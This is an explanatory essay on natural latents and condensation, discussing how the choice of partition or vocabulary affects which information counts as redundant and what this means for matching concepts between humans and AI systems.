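The obvious way to score a partition, by the amount of information in its natural latent, can favour strange partitions. In the earlier example of two cells from each of two cats, grouping the cells by cat gave only the 1 bit that all cats share, while mixing the cats gave 3 bits, made up of the shared bit and each cat's own bit. A search for the largest latent would therefore choose parts that each combine cells from different cats.

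One could instead score latents by their usefulness. In one example, Bob copies some arbitrary green lines from Alice's painting. A reader objected that the lines were a natural latent over the two paintings but hardly a natural concept. Another reader replied that the choice of paintings was arbitrary, not the latent. If the lines had started an art movement popular with business owners, recognising them in someone's house would help predict that person's occupation.

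But usefulness depends on what one wants to predict. Someone about to examine a third cat needs only the bit that all cats share, while someone about to examine more cells from the same two cats would do better with all 3 bits. The data don't determine which of these predictions the score should be based on.

A search can avoid this by keeping every latent it finds instead of choosing one. Dividing the four cells into two parts in every possible way gives four natural latents: the shared bit, the shared bit with the first cat's own bit, the shared bit with the second cat's own bit, and all three. Ruthenis and Daniel C discuss such searches, followed by a step that removes whatever the latents have in common. Here that would leave three separate bits, one for cats in general and one for each cat. This method still takes the division into cells as given, but it doesn't require anyone to choose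 how to group them.

### Condensation

Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, builds this kind of result into its definition. It starts with a list of given variables and allows a separate latent for every nonempty subset of them. The latents whose subsets include a variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. With three given variables there are seven possible latents, though many usually carry no information.

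Abram Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible. Anything relevant to several questions should go in a notebook tagged with all of them, because otherwise the clerk will carry it more than once.

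In the mathematical version, the cost of a question about a set B of given variables is

score(B) = Σ H(ΛA | the latents of all larger subsets that contain A)

The sum covers every subset A that shares at least one variable with B. The score is never less than H(XB), the entropy of the variables in question. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every question.

Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Each word is then chosen independently from cat and dog if the topic is animals, or from hammer and saw if it is tools. Specifying the topic takes 1 bit, and specifying each word within the topic takes 1 more. The table shows how many bits it takes to answer questions about different words.

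| Place of the topic | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate latent, every word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Latent for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Latent for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the latent that covers all three words reaches the minimum in every case. If the topic's latent covers only words 2 and 3, word 1 has to be stored whole, so anyone who asks about words 1 and 2 reads the topic twice.

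The four slips have a perfect condensation, although they have no exact natural latent. One latent, a, belongs to slips 1 and 3, and another, b, belongs to slips 2 and 4. For any grouping of the slips into two parts, the natural latent consists of the latents that belong to slips in both parts. This gives (a, b) when the slips are grouped by person, and a constant when they are grouped by coin, because then neither latent belongs to slips in both parts.

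The same method works for every perfect condensation. Each latent can be computed from any single variable in its subset, so a latent that crosses between two parts can be computed from either. Every other latent belongs to only one part, and the two parts are independent given the crossing latents. So when a perfect condensation exists, a single set of latents gives the redundancy for every two-part grouping of the variables, without having to choose one grouping in advance.

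Condensation also handles copies better. Listing one region of a gas twice stopped the gas's temperature from being a natural latent. In a condensation, that region's molecular details form a latent for the region and its copy, while the temperature remains the latent for all the regions.

### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat's main theorem concerns two people who separately condense the same given variables. If both condensations are perfect, then for any subset A of the variables, the first person's latents for A and all larger subsets containing A together determine the second person's latents for those same subsets, and vice versa. The individual latents need not match, because one person may put some information in the latent for A that the other puts in the latent for one of the larger subsets.

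The proof repeats the argument for natural latents. Any single variable in A determines the second person's collection. Any two of those variables are independent given the first person's latents that contribute to both, so those latents must determine the collection. Adding the other variables in A one at a time narrows the set of latents needed to those that contribute to every variable in A.

Daniel C and Jeremy Gillen have since proved several links between the two theories. Taken together, the latents in an approximate condensation that contribute to more than one variable form an approximate natural latent in the weak sense. If the variables in a subset share almost nothing beyond the latents that contribute to all of them, those latents form a natural latent in the strong sense. Conversely, any natural latent gives a condensation in which the natural latent is attached to the full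 set of variables and each variable's remaining detail is attached to that variable alone. The uniqueness of natural latents then follows as a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

Perfect condensations are rare, however. They require an exact natural latent for every grouping of the given variables into two parts, which already excludes a coin and its faulty record. Two flips and a note of whether they match also have no perfect condensation. If each of the three has its own latent, answering a question about all three takes 3 bits instead of 2. If the note is reconstructed from latents for the two flips, answering a question about the note alone takes 2 bits instead of 1.

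In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat therefore uses a looser condition, which he calls almost perfect condensation. A latent must be readable from any selection of more than a certain number of the variables in its subset, but not necessarily from each variable alone. For example, suppose there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. No single observation reveals a bias, but a die's bias can still be a latent for all the observations that involve it. The condition resembles Wentworth's 2% proposal, except that each latent has its own subset and the latents must also satisfy a form of mediation.

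If the subsets within each of two almost perfect condensations differ by enough variables, the latents should match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of latents in one condensation determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat illustrates this with a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by 1 at every step. Two people might summarise the walk by recording its position at a few moments, then at more moments in between, and so on. If they choose different moments, their latents won't match one to one, but a few of one person's records will give a good idea of each of the other's.

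The looser condition brings back a choice, since someone has to set how many variables are enough. A count may not be the right measure. If the given variables are the colours of points in a picture, a hundred points scattered over a tree reveal more about its shape than a hundred points on one leaf. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a rule about which sets of points nearly cover which others. He would prefer the rule to be approximately unique, but has no argument that it is.

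### What condensation takes as given

Condensation leaves open where the given variables come from. Demski writes that Eisenstat avoided calling them observations because dividing observations into variables is "already putting a conceptual frame on them". Demski prefers to think of the variables as questions someone wants to answer. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) adds that the agreement theorem, like the one for natural latents, assumes that both agents already share these variables. They might be the readings of scientific instruments, for example.

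The size of the given variables can matter too. Demski considers a version of condensation that measures the length of actual messages instead of entropy. Recording one coin flip then takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so including the bias as a latent saves nothing. If each given variable is a long run of flips, the record can be compressed and the bias becomes worth including. Demski calls the need to lump flips together first a blemish, and suggests allowing symbols to have fractional lengths instead.

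Kirchner's experiments show how much the given variables can affect the results. He used word positions as the given variables and patterns from the internal activity of language models as candidate latents. In the openings of children's stories, the best-scoring method found a latent for the phrase "once upon a time there was a". In 12-token stretches of web text that started at random places, no method did noticeably better than storing every token separately. Kirchner warns that web text may still have shared concepts, because a concept that can appear anywhere in a sentence has no fixed position. He therefore suggests trying grammatical units as the given variables.

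Choosing the given variables with the best condensation score doesn't solve the problem. Independent variables always get a perfect score, because each can have its own latent. For example, a coin and its faulty record have no perfect condensation, but the coin and a note of whether the record is right do, because these two are independent. The changes of variables discussed earlier can nearly always produce independent variables from continuous data, so a search allowed to choose its own given variables could reach a perfect score by removing all the redundancy that the latents were supposed to summarise.

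## Does the freedom to choose the partition bring the observer's choice back?

Redundancy was meant to identify good summaries without reference to an observer's aims. Suppose Carol has studied one part of a system and will later have to make predictions about the rest, but doesn't yet know which ones. She can't remember everything, so she keeps only the information her part gives about the rest. When a natural latent exists, it is the smallest summary that contains all of that information. It doesn't depend on Carol's aims, because it covers every prediction she might need to make.

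But Carol started with a line between the part she had studied and the rest of the system. A different line can give a different summary, which leads to an objection:

1. The redundant information in a system depends on the division into parts.
2. Nothing except an observer's interests determines the division.
3. Therefore, the redundant information depends on an observer's interests.

The first premise is true, as the four slips of paper showed, but the dependence is often weak. Wentworth and Lorell expect many choices of well-separated regions in a gas, or of large random groups of dogs, to give about the same latent.

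The second premise is too strong. Carol's line reflects what she has seen rather than what she wants, and the locality of physics also rules out many divisions. Still, an observer's interests can settle a choice that these facts leave open. In the earlier example of thermometers in a room, someone who needs to fill in a broken thermometer's readings has reason to treat each corner's record as a part. Someone who wants to predict tomorrow's readings from today's has reason to treat each day as a part.

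What an observer already knows can also affect redundancy. In the earlier example of air at either 300 or 310 kelvin, the temperature is 1 bit of redundant information across large regions. For someone who has just read a thermometer, that redundancy is zero, because they can't learn anything new about the temperature from any region. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem avoids this problem by comparing only agents who make the same predictions.

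### Defining dogs by what dogs share

A critic of Wentworth's theory similarly objected that defining an everyday concept like "dog" by what dogs share is circular. When Wentworth pointed to clustering, which doesn't need a list of dogs to start from, the critic replied that this only moves the problem from choosing animals to choosing traits. One could record endless properties, and knowing to look at fur, genomes and barking already requires some idea of what dogs are like.

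Wentworth responds that definitions that depend on each other are a problem only if they repeat the same information. For example, "Ann is twice as old as Bob" and "Bob is half as old as Ann" don't determine either age. But "Ann is twice as old as Bob" and "Bob is 20 years younger than Ann" have one solution, in which Ann is 40 and Bob is 20.

Clustering works like the second pair. Suppose six animals weigh 4, 5, 6, 27, 30 and 34 kilograms, and we want to split them into two groups so that each animal's weight is closer to its own group's average than to the other's. Of the 31 possible splits, only the one that separates the three light animals from the three heavy ones meets this condition. Larger problems can have several solutions, though usually not many.

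This example depends on someone having chosen to compare weights. Wentworth agrees that choosing which properties to compare (the axes) is a separate freedom, so he looks for clusters that hardly depend on that choice. For example, grouping animals by genome, by face and fur, or by the sounds they make gives a cluster of dogs each time. The critic considered this stability important but pointed out that it covers only axes people already know to be relevant.

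In a simple model, redundancy usually survives even a random change of partition. Suppose we record 100 traits of dogs and cats that vary independently within each species, and measure each in units of its typical variation. The average dog and the average cat differ by one unit on every trait. Someone who knows both averages misidentifies the species 31% of the time from one trait, but only 1.3% of the time from any 20. If we rotate the axes to replace the traits with 100 random mixtures of them, the error from 20 mixtures is typically between about 0.5% and 3%.

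Two other choices of axes do much worse. Principal component analysis of equal numbers of dogs and cats puts the whole difference between the species into one axis and none into the other 99. A random sample of 20 axes then has only a one-in-five chance of including that one. And if the 100 useful traits are hidden among a million irrelevant ones, a random sample of 20 will almost never include any of them. Robustness therefore holds for many sets of axes, but we can't use it to show that the initial set is suitable.

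Choosing which animals to compare creates a similar problem. The commenter Robert Adragna points out that every subset of a collection of dogs can have its own natural latent. Dogs with three legs and grey fur, for example, share those traits as well as the general traits of dogs. A collection of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets. An AI system couldn't learn a separate concept for every subset of a large collection, so it would need some way to choose which subsets to learn from.

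One possible answer is that some latents are natural over much larger portions of the world than others, so the general traits of dogs would rank above those of three-legged grey dogs. But this ranking adds another standard, and ranking by volume alone would put interstellar gas far above every animal.

### Grue emeralds and Minnesotan weather

Philosophers have studied similar problems with the choice of vocabulary. Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, something is grue if it is green and someone observed it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald observed before that time was therefore both green and grue. The puzzle is why this should lead anyone to expect emeralds first observed later to be green rather than grue, which would mean they were blue.

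Describing emeralds as grue or not grue can preserve the redundancy between them. Suppose all emeralds have the same colour, which is equally likely to be green or blue, and someone records whether each emerald is grue. If we know when people first observed each emerald, every record still reveals the shared colour, because "grue" means green for the early emeralds and blue for the later ones. The records only re-encode each part separately, so the natural latent stays the same.

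The vocabulary does affect exchangeability, the symmetry that de Finetti used to derive a latent. If the emeralds are all green, the early ones are grue and the later ones aren't, so swapping an early record with a later one gives a sequence that can't occur. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also no longer applies if grue changes what people predict about later emeralds, as it does for someone who expects every emerald to be grue.

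David Miller's argument about closeness to the truth fits the partition problem better. Some philosophers count a false theory as closer to the truth if it makes fewer mistakes about basic facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains Miller's reply with an example about weather. Weather is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the number of mistakes a theory makes depends on whether they are counted in terms of hot, rainy and windy or hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

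| Theory | Mistakes about hot, rainy and windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

Whether "Minnesotan" is a more complicated word than "rainy" depends on the vocabulary you start with, so appealing to complexity doesn't help. Someone who starts with the new vocabulary can define rainy weather as weather that is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither.

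The new words are like the earlier notes that recorded whether two coin flips matched, and they can change what is redundant. Suppose the weather somewhere is always either hot, rainy and windy or cold, dry and still, with equal probability. You can work out the full weather from any one of the three ordinary variables, so 1 bit is redundant. In the new vocabulary, the weather is always Minnesotan and Arizonan, so only the temperature varies and nothing is redundant.

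In another place it is always rainy and windy, and hot half the time. Nothing is redundant in the ordinary vocabulary, but in the new one the weather is either all three of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, or none of them, so 1 bit is redundant. Which vocabulary shows redundancy therefore depends on the climate.

One reply to Miller is that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities, because changing only the temperature alters one feature in the first and three in the second. This doesn't help with redundancy, because two forecasters can give the same probability to every kind of day and still disagree about what is redundant. Another reply is that heat, rain and wind are real features of the world, while being Minnesotan is an artificial combination. This reply requires a way to tell which features are real, and the encyclopedia entry suggests checking whether they take part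 in genuine causal relations.

### Choosing variables for causal explanation

Causal relations can also depend on the choice of variables. In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, causes are roughly things one could change in order to change their effects. Franklin-Hall argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* (2016) that Woodward's 2003 version puts too few effective limits on the variables. As a result, it either can't explain why a biological or economic explanation is sometimes better than a more detailed one, or favours explanations that are too abstract. Redundancy has a similar problem with coarse divisions, since putting the whole system into one part makes the conditions for a natural latent trivial.

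For example, suppose a railway switch sends a train along either the left or the right track, and both lead to the station. If one variable records the switch's position, changing it makes no difference to whether the train arrives. But suppose each track has its own variable, which records whether that track is in use, and the train takes the right track. If we keep the left track out of use and take the right track out of use, the train doesn't arrive. Several accounts of causation therefore count the use of the right track, but not the switch's position, as a cause of the arrival.

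Woodward recommends variables that people can change separately and that have stable, relatively simple relationships. Total cholesterol is a poor variable for explaining heart disease because it combines two kinds of cholesterol with different effects. The same increase in the total can be harmful or not, depending on which kind increases.

Woodward accepts that the right variables depend on the goal of an inquiry, but he distinguishes broad goals, such as causal explanation, from a researcher's personal preferences. Once the goal is clear, the system determines which variables serve it. The same reasoning could apply to the choice of parts. For example, grouping the slips of paper by person makes sense if the goal is to learn what would survive the loss of one person's records.

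Other criteria for good causal variables conflict with redundancy. One is that the variables can be adjusted separately. Because nobody can turn one patch of a rigid gear without turning the rest, this criterion would favour the angle of the whole gear over the positions of its patches, even though the patches make its rotation redundant.

Woodward also defines causes without choosing a single set of variables. Whether one thing is a direct cause of another depends on which other variables are included, but it is a contributing cause if it counts as one under at least one suitable set of variables. The equivalent definition of redundancy would be far too broad, because some change of variables could make almost any information redundant. Requiring information to be redundant in every division would be too strict, since even for the four slips only a constant meets that requirement.

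### Natural properties

David Lewis's realist answer is that some properties are better than others regardless of who uses them. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) first describes abundant properties, one for any collection of things. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Such properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Lewis therefore proposes a small group of natural properties that account for real similarities and causal powers.

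Lewis needs perfectly natural properties partly to explain what makes a law of nature simple. Without them, someone could make any complicated theory look simple by inventing a word, F, that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. The theory could then be stated as "everything is F". Lewis blocks this trick by requiring the basic vocabulary to refer only to perfectly natural properties. A similar rule could block changes of variables invented to create or remove redundancy.

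Natural properties can also help pick out objects. Lewis compares a cat named Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's edge but not at the chunk's. This gives even an observer with no interest in cats a reason to treat Bruce as a part of the world.

People can influence which objects exist without making this distinction arbitrary. For example, if they built vehicles halfway between minivans and pickup trucks, the two clusters might eventually merge. But they would have to change which vehicles exist, not just look at them differently.

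Lewis's proposal is better at ruling out strange variables than at choosing how to group ordinary ones. It counts a property as more natural the more simply it can be defined in terms of perfectly natural ones, and one corner's temperatures over many days are about as simple to describe as one day's temperatures in every corner. *Natural Properties* describes a worry from the philosopher Theodore Sider that everyday properties such as being green may have only infinitely long definitions. In that case, green and grue would be equally natural by this measure.

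Some philosophers reject the distinction and think it projects human concerns onto the world. But suppose Lewis is right and we use natural properties to choose the parts. Redundancy could then explain how concepts such as "dog" arise from more basic properties, but not why those basic properties are natural.

### Relative to a division, but still a fact

Another reply is that redundancy depends on the division without being subjective, just as velocity depends on the frame of reference. A passenger walking forward on a train might move at 5 kilometres per hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both are facts, and the passenger can't change either by choosing a different frame. Likewise, once someone specifies the parts and the probabilities, their interests have no effect on what is redundant.

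This shows that the objection's conclusion is ambiguous. Interests can affect which division someone uses, but not which information is redundant in that division. The comparison is limited, though, because anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one of the passenger's velocities into the other, while no such conversion exists between natural latents. When the slips are grouped by coin, the natural latent is a constant, so no one could infer from it that grouping them by person makes 2 bits redundant.

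The best summary for a mechanic is also a fact once someone specifies the mechanic's job, so being a fact relative to a choice does little to set redundancy apart. Redundancy's advantage is that one division can serve many purposes, as the gear example showed.

People can also agree on a division that isn't uniquely correct, just as drivers can agree on which side of the road to use. Wentworth and Lorell need both agents to make the same predictions about only two parts, and the agents may disagree about everything else.

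The agents' latents can match even if their parts aren't identical. Suppose Alice and Bob each divide a gas into two large regions, and each of Alice's regions overlaps a different one of Bob's. If Alice's latent makes her regions independent, it also makes the two overlaps independent, because they lie inside her regions. The same is true of Bob's latent. If each overlap is large enough to reveal both latents, the theorem applies to the overlaps, and the latents must match.

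Bodies and sensors also limit how agents can divide the world. People can measure and change the pressure of a gas, but not the velocity of each molecule. Woodward points out that physics explains this, because pressure stays stable over the scales at which people act. These limits don't depend on anyone's interests, but they can still differ between agents. In Shalizi and Moore's approach, for example, the best description depends on what someone can observe. This answers the second premise of the objection, but it doesn't make redundancy independent of the observer.

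### Two agents who divide the same slips differently

Alice and Bob both know how the four slips recorded two coin flips, so they assign the same probability to every combination. Alice will see one person's slips and have to predict the other's, so she groups the slips by person. Her natural latent contains both flips, or 2 bits. Bob will see both records of the first flip and have to predict the records of the second, so he groups the slips by coin. His natural latent is a constant, because seeing the first flip doesn't help him predict the second.

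The translation theorem doesn't apply, because Bob's latent mediates between his parts but not between Alice's. With Alice's parts, Bob's latent, which is a constant, has a mediation error of 2 bits, and Alice's latent has a redundancy error of 0. The approximate version of the theorem therefore shows only that Bob's latent leaves at most 2 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. This would be true of any latent, since Alice's contains only 2 bits.

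The mismatch can be harder to notice when Alice and Bob find the same amount of redundant information. Suppose the system consists of two independent coin flips and a note of whether they match. Alice and Bob can choose divisions in which each finds 1 bit of redundant information, but Alice's bit is the first flip and Bob's is the second.

Neither agent has made a mistake, and translation is still possible. If Alice tells Bob how she divides the system, he can calculate her latent from the probabilities they share. Otherwise, he has to guess her division. There are only 7 ways to group four variables into two parts, but more than 8 million ways to group 24, and changes of variables add infinitely many more.

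Different experiences can lead to the same kind of mismatch. Someone who lives where every tree is a fir might compare individual trees and form a concept that includes needles and cones, while someone who has seen many kinds of trees might compare the kinds and form a concept without them. They could both use the word "tree" for years and notice the difference only when they came across an acacia.

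### Translating between human and AI concepts

Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents can help people and AI systems understand each other. Both could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts. Alice and Bob's example shows that working this out is a large part of understanding each other, because even perfectly matching predictions don't reveal how another agent divides the world.

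Evidence suggests that concepts often match in practice. Children can learn a new word from a few examples, although there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into dogs and non-dogs. They must therefore start with a short list of likely meanings, and their list must resemble other people's. Wentworth and Lorell also cite human-interpretable structure inside neural networks and the successful merging of separate networks.

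This evidence is encouraging, but it comes mainly from agents that have a lot in common. Children have human bodies, and many neural networks learn from text and pictures that people have divided into words, images and captions. The evidence therefore gives less reason to expect a match with an AI system that learned from very different sensors.

Observing an AI system's behaviour may not be enough to find its division. Lewis makes a similar point about interpreting people. If we start with a sensible account of someone's beliefs and desires and swap possible worlds that contain the same evidence and behaviour, the new account may credit the person with absurd beliefs or desires but fit their behaviour equally well. Lewis therefore favours interpretations that use natural properties. Researchers studying an AI system can examine its internal activity as well as its behaviour, and they often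 know what data it learned from.

Scientists face a similar difficulty when they want a concept to remain useful in later theories. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can guarantee that it will if the new theory makes the same predictions about the same parts and explains how they interact. But a new theory may change the parts. Relativity, for example, has no single way to divide the world into moments.

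Agreeing on the parts may not be enough to translate a particular concept between agents. The theorem shows that two natural latents contain the same information, but not that they organise it in the same way. One commenter worries that an AI system might have concepts both of what is good and of what only seems good. Suppose a person's latent records whether an action is good and whether it seems good, while the AI system's latent records whether it seems good and whether appearances are accurate. Each latent determines the other, but no single variable in the AI system's latent means "good". Someone looking for one might settle on "seems good", which matches "good" whenever appearances are accurate.
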